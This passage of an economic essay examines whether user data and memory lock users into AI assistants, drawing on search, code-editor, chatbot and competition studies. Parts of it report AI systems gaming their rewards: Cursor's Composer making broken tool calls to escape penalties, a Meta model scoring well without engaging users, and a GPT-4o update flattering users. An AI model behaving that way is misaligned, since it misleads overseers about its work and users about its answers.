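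Sharing increases total value in both cases because the entrant's product is worth $10 as soon as it has the data, so nobody has to use the worse versions. But users gain only in the case where the entrant was otherwise too far behind to compete hard. A regulator would need to know which case it was facing, and the two examples differ only in how patient the companies are.

Hagiu and Wright find that data sharing harms users in a wider range of cases when the learning is within-user, because companies then already compete harder for each person. This finding may not carry over to portable memory, because under their rule companies share data whether or not users ask, while portability applies only to users who choose to move. In the telephone cases, prices fell both times that numbers became portable, which is also reassuring.

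*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) raises a different objection. Copying a memory takes almost no effort, but keeping it accurate takes continuing effort from the person it describes and the company that maintains it. In the paper's model, portability makes existing memories more widely available but reduces the supply of new ones, because people contribute less as each additional use exposes them further. This seems a more serious concern when companies license memories to many buyers than when a translator moves hers once and deletes the original. The paper derives the effect from theory and tests its methods on simulated data, so the size of the effect among real users is unknown.

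Sharing an old dataset may not be enough. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026), a paper on competition policy, argues that market power increasingly comes from control over how future data is generated and who can use it. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, only the previous period's data lowers costs, so a company that received a single copy of old data would soon fall behind again.

Privacy rules can have the opposite effect from data sharing. Hagiu and Wright note that if a new law led most people to keep their conversations out of training, an incumbent that had finished learning would lose nothing, while an entrant would find it harder to catch up. A rule that applies equally to both companies can therefore favour the one with more data, though that isn't a reason to deny people the choice.

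### Does memory become more valuable the deeper it gets?

The worked example assumed that each period of learning adds the same amount until learning stops. Brcic (2025) goes much further in *The Memory Wars*, arguing that doubling what an assistant remembers about someone more than doubles its usefulness to them. He calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and considers AI memory the most powerful form of lock-in yet created.

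The argument is based on two rules of thumb about the value of networks. Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value depends on the number of possible pairs of members, *n(n − 1)/2*. Under Reed's law, it depends on the number of possible groups of two or more, *2ⁿ − n − 1*. Brcic suggests that memories can combine in the same way to produce new insights. Going from 10 memories to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of groups from 1,013 to 1,048,555.

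Those figures count combinations, and most combinations are worthless. It's useful to know that the translator has no car and that she uses British spelling, but nothing follows from putting the two facts together. Combining memories also can't reveal anything about her that her history doesn't support. Chen, Qin and Lin prove a version of this in their model, where a memory's value can't exceed that of the experience it was extracted from.

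Brcic's direct evidence is his own experience. An assistant with a long record of him produced an analysis of his blind spots that he found insightful, and he came to prefer it for complex tasks over assistants that knew him less well. This supports the modest claim that memory is valuable, but it can't show how that value changes as memory accumulates. Brcic acknowledges this in his section on future work and calls for studies to measure it.

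Most of the measurements since then point towards diminishing returns. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated people's tastes from more than 115,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They simulated a service that learns one user's tastes from her choices and picks the answer she would like best. After 10 choices, the service had closed 29% of the gap between no knowledge of her tastes and perfect knowledge of them, and after 40 it had closed 58%. On average, each of the first 10 choices closed about three times as much of the gap as each of the next 30.

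*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) also found that its method improved sharply with the first item from a user's history and by less with each additional item. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), performance rose quickly with the first few items, then levelled off and sometimes dipped. *Less is More* (2026) found no clear benefit in giving a shopping assistant 50 past purchases instead of 5.

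More history can even make answers worse. In one test in *LUCid* (2026), a model answered with 74.4% accuracy when it had only the relevant part of a user's history. Accuracy fell to 60.3% when it had 5 sessions to search through and to 47.5% when it had 200, barely above the 46.1% it scored with no history. The drop reflects the difficulty of finding the relevant memories more than their value, so a better search method could recover much of the loss.

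*Individual Turing Test* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for the value of a long user history. A model learned to imitate one person's messages, and it kept improving as the researchers added older messages, up to about eight years' worth, before levelling off and declining slightly. More data may therefore keep helping for years when a task depends on someone's whole manner of writing, although even here the gains were steady and didn't accelerate.

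Brcic could still be right about particular tasks. An assistant that has nine of the ten documents needed for a tax return can't complete it, so the tenth adds more than the other nine combined. Hagiu and Wright allow for this with an S-shaped learning curve, which is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and flattens again. A user partway up this curve would see her assistant improve faster and faster, as Brcic describes. But the improvement would eventually level off, and a rival given the same ten documents could complete the return too.

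Diminishing returns make lock-in weaker than Brcic fears, because a new assistant can regain much of the lost value quickly. They also suggest that a small export could preserve much of that value. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for tables or short answers, and gave them to a single model. They estimated that users would prefer the resulting answers to the model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. Choosing the best of ten models' answers for each user did about as well, at 65%.

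These figures cover only style, and much of the gain came from a preference for links. Nobody has plotted a similar curve for the facts and working habits that the translator would miss most.

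## How much user data has improved products in practice

Researchers have plotted a learning curve for data pooled from many users, but they studied a search engine, not an assistant. The effect is easier to measure in search because each click records which page someone chose after typing certain words, and the engine can use that record directly when the next person types the same words.

### What extra clicks did for a small search engine

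Cliqz was a small German search engine that promised its users privacy. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Cliqz ran for the researchers in April 2020. They ranked a week's searches by popularity, divided them into five groups and drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 using 12 different amounts of its past-search data, from 0.1% to 100%, without changing its algorithm or its index of web pages. People who didn't know which engine had produced the results rated them from 1 to 7 for a sample of 493 searches.

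| Group of searches | Average searches per week | Share of all searches | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Almost none beyond 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Almost none beyond 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Almost none beyond 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

The raters found Cliqz about as good as Google for popular searches but much worse for rare ones, where Google's quality fell only slightly. Rare searches made up 74% of the total, so they account for most of the difference between the two search engines. The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* also counts the searches that returned no results. Cliqz returned no results for 250 of the 493 searches when it used 1% of its data, and for 16 when it used all of it.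 Google and Bing returned results for every search.

The method may exaggerate how much rare searches gained from more data. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen percentage and rounded down. At the 90% level, a link with 10 clicks kept 9, but a link with one click kept none. Removing a random tenth of the data would have left nine in ten of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for other reasons, including that an engine with less data would also have had a less well-trained algorithm. The rounding doesn't affect the comparison with Google, for which Cliqz used all its data.

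Nobody knows whether Google's data would have made Cliqz as good as Google. Two days after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

### Losing the leader's help

A second experiment lasted long enough to show a smaller company learning. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese technology company whose app suggests searches as people type. The company was new to search, so it paid the market leader for suggestions and mixed them with its own. For 108 days in 2021, it withheld the leader's suggestions from a random half of more than 2.3 million users.

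Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the other half. The gap started at 8–9% and had roughly halved by the last few weeks. It was smaller for search terms people had already entered many times, which suggests that the company's system was learning from clicks on its own suggestions. New users of the search bar showed the same pattern, so the recovery wasn't simply due to users getting used to worse suggestions.

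The company never saw the leader's click records, only suggestions derived from them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its algorithm. The company also couldn't easily train its own system on the borrowed suggestions. Each one it displayed took a place where it could have tested a suggestion of its own, and Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on a leader can slow a smaller firm's development.

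Better results don't necessarily attract more users. People who lost the market leader's suggestions clicked on fewer suggestions but searched just as often. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's data would leave Google's market share unchanged.

A search engine has no clicks to learn from when a query is new, but a language model can answer a new question because it has learned from a vast amount of text as well as from earlier users. Rare requests, which Cliqz handled badly, may therefore be less of a barrier for new assistants than for new search engines. Models can still answer badly, though, and users are often the first to notice.

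### How a chat can improve the next model

Suppose ChatGPT writes a letter for the translator and addresses her client too informally. She could click the thumbs-down button to tell OpenAI that something was wrong. She could also type "use the formal address", which identifies the mistake and how to fix it. If she were a programmer using an AI code editor, she wouldn't need to do either, because the editor could record whether she accepted its suggestion and how she changed it.

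A developer can use such records in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the qualities OpenAI tries to score. Developers can also train a model to imitate good answers from conversations.

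OpenAI tests a new version of a model by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The results help it decide which model to release, even if none of those conversations enter the training data.

Whether the translator's chats can enter that data depends on her account. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* She can opt out, but only for new conversations. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. It also promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* not to train on material from businesses, schools and developers who use the API unless they opt in. Google also trains Gemini on consumers' prompts and replies.

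These defaults weaken the usual account of the feedback loop, in which every customer adds to the leader's data. For example, a contract with a large bank may bring OpenAI a lot of money but no conversations to train on.

### How much information a correction contains

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an assistant's answer and asked two models to revise each answer with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

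The comments clearly contained information that the models couldn't work out alone. But the better model gained less from them, which suggests that developers may need fewer corrections as models get better at finding their own mistakes. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The models also weren't trained on the comments. Each model read a comment and revised one answer, so the results don't show how much a future model would learn from millions of comments.

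Before running the test, the researchers used a model to remove feedback that applied only to the person who gave it, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. This left 48% of the feedback. The removed feedback could still help an assistant serve the same user, but it would be a poor guide to what everyone else wanted. A developer with a billion comments may have only about half a billion that help it learn across users, and fewer after it discards those that are wrong or unclear.

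In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), models trained on users' feedback improved on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that earlier studies underestimated feedback because they relied on AI judges. In the real cases where only the revision made with the user's comment had fixed the problem, their AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A judge that overlooks a mistake will also overlook its correction, which is a plausible reason to distrust some disappointing results, but the size of the true gains is still unknown. Tests in working products don't need an AI judge because the users decide.

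### Gains in products people use

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has some of the clearest results. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions people accept. In their simplified example, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is:

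*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The version trained with this method made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions for the same number of requests. Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which is useful but quite different from learning to write much better code.

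Cursor's coding agent, Composer, also learns from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These improvements are modest, but a company that made one every few weeks would soon have a much better product.

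Composer also learned to raise its score without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

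Individual reactions are so noisy that each training cycle uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), which a company with few users would struggle to collect. The data also has to come from the current model or one very close to it, so old records lose much of their value. Requiring Cursor to give last year's logs to a competitor might therefore help that competitor less than the size of the logs would suggest.

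*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, from training a code-completion model on what programmers eventually wrote after seeing its suggestions. The software records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working in the gap, and saves the result. Another model trims it to a reasonable length for a single suggestion. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all their code written by the AI also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come just from making fewer suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25% to almost 38%.

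Dong and colleagues argue that such data gives a leading product a "strategic moat", since more users provide more examples of unusual problems. Their main result supports this less than it first appears to, because they kept the main training set at 50,000 examples and spent the five months improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed them. The product had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The training set was equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. Many requests would yield no usable example, but a company with a fraction of Tencent's users could still collect 50,000.

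The researchers tested the effect of volume separately, on Python code only. Apart from a few outliers, performance kept improving as the number of examples rose from 30,000 to 200,000. They measured performance by how closely the model's output matched reference code, not by whether programmers accepted it. The test stopped at 200,000 examples, so it can't show whether a company with hundreds of millions would have an advantage over one with a few million.

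### Chat characters at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a feedback loop closer to an ordinary chatbot's. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, it released eight new versions of the model behind these characters and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (roughly how often people used the characters at all) and up to 19.4% in depth (how much they used them when they did).

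The exception was version 12. Meta had trained scoring models to predict which answers people would find engaging, and on prompts from real users, one of these models scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time. But when Meta released version 12, depth fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to produce answers that scored well rather than answers that users found engaging. Meta now treats any result above 65% in this comparison as a warning.

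Even with millions of users, Meta relied mainly on paid annotators. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help select training examples. One of the largest improvements came mostly before the public launch. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, the last before launch, and to 5.8% in version 8. An entrant can hire annotators too, but it has to pay for judgements that a popular service gets partly for free.

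### When users approved of a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

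The problem didn't show up in the product test because the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April, recognised the problem over the following two days and began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. More ratings reduce random error, but they can't correct a tendency that many raters share. If people slightly favour flattery, a company with 500 million users will measure that preference more precisely than one with 5 million, and may train on it more confidently. Learning from users made the product worse for them while measured approval held up, contrary to the assumption in the previous section's models that such learning improves a product.

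Widespread use also exposed the mistake within days, when months of internal testing might have missed it. A large user base can be valuable for finding faults even when its ratings are a poor target for training. OpenAI has since added tests for this kind of flattery and agreement, known as sycophancy, and committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

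### Catching up without the leader's users

Much of a model's knowledge comes from public text, which any developer can collect. Feedback on whether an answer was good is harder to replace, but in some fields a computer can provide it. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor took working software with a large set of tests, had an agent remove a feature, and asked the model to rebuild it. If the tests passed, the model had succeeded, so no user had to rate the result. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic (artificially created) tasks as it did for Composer 2.

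*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the resulting model came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Cursor also has plenty of user data, so this isn't a pure example of catching up without it, but a developer with no users could create the same kind of task.

Automatic checks can detect American spelling in the translator's letters, but they can't establish that a letter is warm enough for a particular client. User feedback should therefore be most useful in work that depends on taste, tact or private knowledge, and least useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

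Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If OpenAI's users have taught ChatGPT to write better letters, a rival can acquire part of that improvement by training on enough of those letters, without seeing any user ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that when a strong model rewrote a weaker model's answer using a person's feedback, the result wasn't necessarily better than an answer the strong model wrote from scratch. This suggests that access to the strong model could be worth about as much to the weaker model's developer as the feedback.

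Distillation has legal and practical limits. Lei and colleagues note that OpenAI's API terms in 2024 prohibited customers from using its output to develop a competing product. A developer who only copies another model will also tend to stay behind it. Still, that developer has an advantage over the Chinese search company, which could display the leader's suggestions but couldn't easily learn from them.

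An entrant can also start with open weights, the parameters of a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Dong and colleagues built Tencent's code-completion model by further training DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another Chinese company, so they didn't need to repeat DeepSeek's work before they could learn from their own programmers. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, though many of these models may have hardly any users.

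The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months. That lead is valuable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the leader's data puts it permanently out of reach. ChatGPT has had an enormous number of users for years, and if their conversations gave OpenAI a decisive and growing advantage, developers without them should be falling further behind. However, some open-weight developers may have distilled the leaders' models, benefiting indirectly from the leaders' user data by training on the models' answers. If so, that data would partly explain how rivals catch up, and their progress would not show that it has no value.

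This route also depends on someone continuing to publish model weights. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. OpenAI has moved slightly the other way, adding open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed.

### Businesses that become skilled with one model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes a separate "data flywheel" that locks businesses in through what they learn from using a model, even if the model itself doesn't improve. Suppose a translation agency builds a letter-writing service on Claude. After a year, its staff know which instructions Claude follows reliably, where it tends to make mistakes and how to check its work, so each new feature takes them less time. If they moved to Gemini, they could reuse their test letters but would have to relearn much of the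 rest.

This loop can happen without Anthropic training on anything the agency's customers write, so the privacy defaults for business accounts don't affect it.

In the paper's model, an established developer chooses a fee and how much technical information to publish, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Openness helps customers adapt its model now but also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. Its best strategy depends on how quickly customers gain experience:

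- If they learn little, it charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that they will leave.
- If they learn more, it keeps the fee high but publishes less, which makes leaving harder.
- If they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee so that they use the model heavily and build up enough experience to stay. It can then afford to publish more again, though not everything.

A rule requiring full openness can backfire in the last case. The competitor becomes so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer keep its customers and stops offering the low fee. Customers then invest less in the first period, and this loss can exceed what they later gain from switching easily. If their experience is useful with any model, the problem can disappear.

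The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much experience transfers between real models. A business can influence how much transfers, for example by keeping its tests and records of past mistakes in a form that works with any supplier.

### Separating data from money, skill and reach

A developer with more users usually has more of everything else too. The Cliqz experiment isolates data best because the software and index stayed the same. The Tencent result mixes the value of users' edits with the skill of the engineers who spent five months refining them. In Meta's case, engagement rose while the company was also changing its training methods and adding features, but it tested some of the changes separately:

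| Change tested at Meta | Rise in breadth of engagement |
|---|---|
| Training on prompts from the newest model's users instead of older models' users | 1.6% |
| Using a different reinforcement learning method | 1.52% |
| Letting characters create images on request | 1.7% |

Fresh user data, a better algorithm and a new feature each had about the same effect. The fresh data also raised depth by 10.6%, so it may have been the most valuable of the three overall. But both versions in the fresh-data test learned from users' prompts and differed only in how old the prompts were, so the test can't show how well Meta would have done without user data.

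A company can get user data through distribution even if few people have chosen its product. From 2017, 1% of Firefox downloads in Germany came with a Cliqz extension that collected anonymised records of what people searched for and clicked on, including when they used Google. This let Cliqz learn from its main competitor's users without persuading them to switch. It still had far less data than Google and still had trouble with rare searches.

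Comparing whole companies is less precise. Far more people in Zou's survey relied mainly on ChatGPT than on Claude, yet Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took the top two places on those coding benchmarks, so the total number of users evidently doesn't determine quality. But the two assistants had similar shares for coding, so Anthropic may have had nearly as much of the most relevant data as OpenAI.

Revenue may explain much of the product improvement that people attribute to user data. More subscribers bring in more revenue, which pays for computing power and researchers. These improve the model, which attracts more subscribers. From outside, this cycle looks the same as a data feedback loop, but a new company with enough investment can enter it without any user conversations. Portability would also affect this cycle more directly than it would affect a data loop, because a user who switches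 assistants takes her subscription with her.

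## Do distributed systems stagnate?

If users could leave an assistant easily, they and their subscriptions might spread across more companies. Some engineers and economists would expect progress to slow as a result, because a system with many independent owners is harder to change than a system with one. But people use the word "distributed" for at least three arrangements, and the worry applies to each of them differently:

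- **Competing assistants.** ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each belong to one company, which can change its own product overnight.
- **User-held memory.** The translator keeps her memory in a file or account that she controls, and whichever assistant she uses reads it. A single company still runs each model.
- **A shared protocol.** Independent companies agree on rules for storing and exchanging memory, much as email providers agree on how to deliver messages. A new rule takes effect only as each company adopts it.

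The stagnation argument also conflates three claims. First, useful improvements often need several parties to change at once, and if nobody can compel them to, the features they share stop improving. Second, if five companies split the users equally, each learns from only a fifth of the conversations. Third, a company may spend less on building a memory that its rivals can import.

| Argument | Competing assistants | User-held memory | Shared protocol |
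|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can compel adoption | Doesn't apply | Applies to the file format, not the models | Applies fully |
| Split data teaches each company less | Applies | Applies only if users also spread out | Applies only if users also spread out |
| Companies invest less in what rivals can import | Applies if users can export | Applies | Applies |

### Why shared protocols freeze

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, gave the best-known version of the coordination argument. *Reflections* (Marlinspike, 2016), a post often called "The ecosystem is moving", explains why he wouldn't let Signal's users exchange messages with people on servers he didn't control. Systems in which separately run servers follow common rules, such as email, are called federated.

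Marlinspike had once expected to federate Signal when its development slowed down, but he came to think its development would never slow. The internet's engineers had spent 20 years trying to move to a second version of IP, the protocol that carries its traffic. HTTP, which delivers web pages, had reached version 1.1 in 1997 and, by his account, stopped there. Email still had no end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, but WhatsApp had added this encryption for more than a billion people in one software update.

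Marlinspike anticipated the reply that a protocol can allow extensions. XMPP, an open messaging protocol, has many, but different apps support different ones. If the translator picks an XMPP app without video, nobody else can video call her either. He thought patchy support was often worse than none, because people never know whether a feature will work.

*Concealing for Freedom*, a scholarly book on encrypted messaging, reports that developers and trainers widely quoted the post as a reason to choose centralised tools.

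In *My first impressions of web3*, Marlinspike (2022) tested a newer attempt at decentralisation, in which apps keep their records on a blockchain, a database maintained by many independent computers. He built two apps and created an NFT, a token that stands for a digital item. Phones and browsers can't take part in a blockchain directly, so nearly every app reached it through one of two companies and accepted the data they sent back without checking it. When the marketplace OpenSea removed his NFT, it also disappeared from the wallet app on his phone. The token was still on the blockchain, but the wallet relied on OpenSea for the list of what he owned.

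OpenSea was also adding features that the underlying standard lacked, such as royalties for artists, because it was too late to change the standard. Marlinspike called this "the worst of both worlds" because one company had control, yet the system was still too distributed to change quickly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that much of the criticism was right about the present but missed where the technology was going (Fortune, 2022).

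### What Matrix conceded and what it disputed

Matrix is an open protocol for messaging between separately run servers, so its developers had reason to want Marlinspike to be wrong. Matrix's *On Privacy versus Freedom* (2020), a reply to his 2016 post, nevertheless concedes that the team took about six times as long to reach the same set of features with Matrix as with its earlier centralised messaging system. It also concedes that users had gathered on one server, which held about 35% of the visible network.

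Matrix's developers replied that an open protocol can keep changing. They had set up a formal process for agreeing changes, had seen little fragmentation, and said they could move as fast as centralised rivals when they pushed a feature. They made an exception for end-to-end encryption by default, which they were still finishing. This was awkward for their argument because encryption was Marlinspike's main example and WhatsApp had managed it almost four years earlier. Hundreds of other proposed changes were also waiting.

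Their main reply was that people want more than speed. In an open network, users can choose their server and app, decide how much history to keep, and build things that the protocol's designers never thought of. Staltz, who also develops a protocol, agrees that protocols are slower but argues that people can depend on a system that doesn't change. Marlinspike partly accepted this in 2016, when he wrote that federation appeals to people in part because it stops companies from imposing changes users don't want. Someone who wants to open her assistant's memory in ten years might be happy with a file format that rarely changes.

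### Open systems that did change

The web is a poor example of a frozen system. HTTP/2 became a standard in May 2015, a year before Marlinspike described HTTP as stuck, and the sample requests in his 2022 essay use HTTP/2. *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’* adds that he ignored HTML, the standard built on top of HTTP. Changes to HTML and the languages used with it brought video, animation and whole applications to web pages, while HTTP 1.1 continued to deliver those pages.

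HTTP/2 could spread because a browser and a website can use it without anyone else's help. If either doesn't support it, they use the older version and the page still loads. Google also ran a popular browser and some of the busiest websites, so it could test an early version at both ends before asking others to adopt it.

Email has changed in similar ways. Mail servers began encrypting messages in transit whenever both ends supported it. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove that their messages came from the addresses shown, and businesses that wanted to reach Gmail inboxes had to comply. This complicates Marlinspike's worst-of-both-worlds argument, because a company with enough of the users can sometimes force an open system to change, though the company also chooses the direction.

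End-to-end encryption has gone much less well in email because falling back to unencrypted messages defeats its purpose. If the translator wants to send a confidential contract but her client's app can't decrypt it, she must send it unprotected or not at all. XMPP had the same problem. It got a modern encryption extension in 2015, but the extension only works between people whose apps support it. The new version of IP has a milder form of the problem, since a network that adopts it must keep supporting the old version for everyone who hasn't switched.

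An open system can improve when two parties benefit from a change immediately and the rest can ignore it. It tends to stagnate when a change is useless or unsafe until nearly everyone has adopted it.

Most changes to an assistant's memory look like the easier kind, which one developer can make alone. The translator doesn't need her clients to use the same memory format. If Claude started marking facts with an expiry date, she would benefit while using Claude, even if no other assistant did the same. The dates might still be useful if she switched assistants, because a language model can understand "out of date after July 2026" in plain text without its developer adding support for it. Older software needed a programmer to define every new field, so a memory format should be able to work with more disagreement among developers than XMPP could.

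Promises about privacy are harder to keep. Suppose she marks a note about her health as "delete everywhere" or "never use for advertising". A single assistant can break the promise by ignoring the mark, and she may not find out. Marlinspike's argument is strong for rules like these.

### Splitting the data five ways

Competing assistants don't need to coordinate their updates, but they do divide up the data. Suppose an assistant's error rate falls in proportion to *n*^−0.3, where *n* is the number of conversations it has learned from. Five companies with equal shares each have *n*/5, so compared with one company that has everything, each makes more errors by a factor of:

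*(n/5)^−0.3 ÷ n^−0.3 = 5^0.3 ≈ 1.62*

If the single company would get 10% of letters wrong, each of the five would get about 16.2% wrong. That is a serious loss, and its relative size stays the same as the market grows.

It stays the same only because this curve never flattens. Suppose instead that learning stops after 100 million conversations. If the whole market has 300 million, each of the five companies has 60 million and makes about 17% more errors than a single company with all the data would. If the market has 500 million, each company has 100 million, and splitting the data causes no extra errors. A real product can stop improving on some tasks while still improving on others. Cliqz's search results, for example, levelled off for common searches but kept improving for rare ones.

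Separate companies may also try different methods. Suppose each company makes one attempt at a better way of training, with a 30% chance of success, and a success cuts its errors by 40%. A single company succeeds 30% of the time, but at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time. If everyone then moves to the best assistant, the average error rates are:

| Stage of learning | One company, one attempt | Best of five companies |
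|---|---|---|
| More data still helps, as in the first example | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Learning has levelled off, at 10% for everyone | 8.8% | 6.7% |

In this example, variety doesn't make up for the lost data while the curve is steep, but easily does once it is flat. The benefit of having five companies also depends on people being able to switch to the one that succeeded, so lock-in would waste some of it.

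A single company could make all five attempts itself and keep the data together, which would beat every figure in the table, but it may not have much reason to do so.

### What a monopolist gains from an invention

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares how much an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a company in a competitive market. Suppose the number of people who subscribe to an assistant, in millions, is 10 minus its monthly price in dollars. Serving each subscriber costs $6 a month, and an invention would cut that to $4.

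Before the invention, a monopolist makes the most profit by charging $8, which brings in 2 million subscribers and a profit of $4 million a month. Afterwards it would charge $7 and earn $9 million, a gain of $5 million. In a competitive market, the price starts at $6 and nobody makes a profit. If only one company had the invention, it could charge just under $6, win all 4 million subscribers and earn $8 million.

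| Who might invent | Monthly profit without the invention | Monthly profit with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure monopolist | $4 million | $9 million | $5 million |
| A company in a competitive market | $0 | $8 million | $8 million |
| A monopolist whose rival will otherwise get it | $0 | $9 million | $9 million |

The secure monopolist gains least from an invention because part of its new profit only replaces profit it already had, which economists call the replacement effect. The table's last row shows the opposite result. If a rival will otherwise get the invention and take the market, the monopolist has more to lose than anyone else has to gain, so it should invest the most. A monopolist therefore has less reason to innovate when its position is secure. Users who can't leave make it more secure, so portability could push a dominant company to innovate faster even if few people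 used it.

The calculation is about making an existing product more cheaply. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can also reverse for new products. A monopolist that sells both the old product and a better new one can have more reason to introduce the new one than a company that must compete with the seller of the old one.

Large companies have some advantages in innovation. Arrow himself pointed out that invention is risky and hard to insure, and that a large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours large firms, cites a review of 95 studies that found a positive average effect of firm size on innovation. But a company can be large without being a monopoly, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all be large enough to spread their risks while still facing competition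 from each other.

### The inverted U

If too little competition makes companies complacent and too much leaves them no profit to gain by investing, innovation should peak in between. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for this pattern among 311 British-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, so an industry with no profits scored 1.

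Patents first rose with competition and then fell. They peaked at about 0.95 on the competition index, a margin of roughly 5% of sales, which was close to the level of the typical industry in the data. Because successful inventions can reduce competition, Aghion and colleagues also used policy changes that governments had made for other reasons, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

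Their explanation depends on how far apart the companies are. When two companies are level, competition lowers both companies' profits, and either can raise its own by getting ahead. A company far behind has little profit to lose, so more competition mainly reduces what it would earn after catching up, and it tries less hard to do so.

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, a laboratory experiment in which people decided how much imaginary firms would spend on research. More competition raised spending by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it for firms that were behind, particularly when little time was left. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but a laboratory game can't show the level of competition at which innovation would peak in a real industry.

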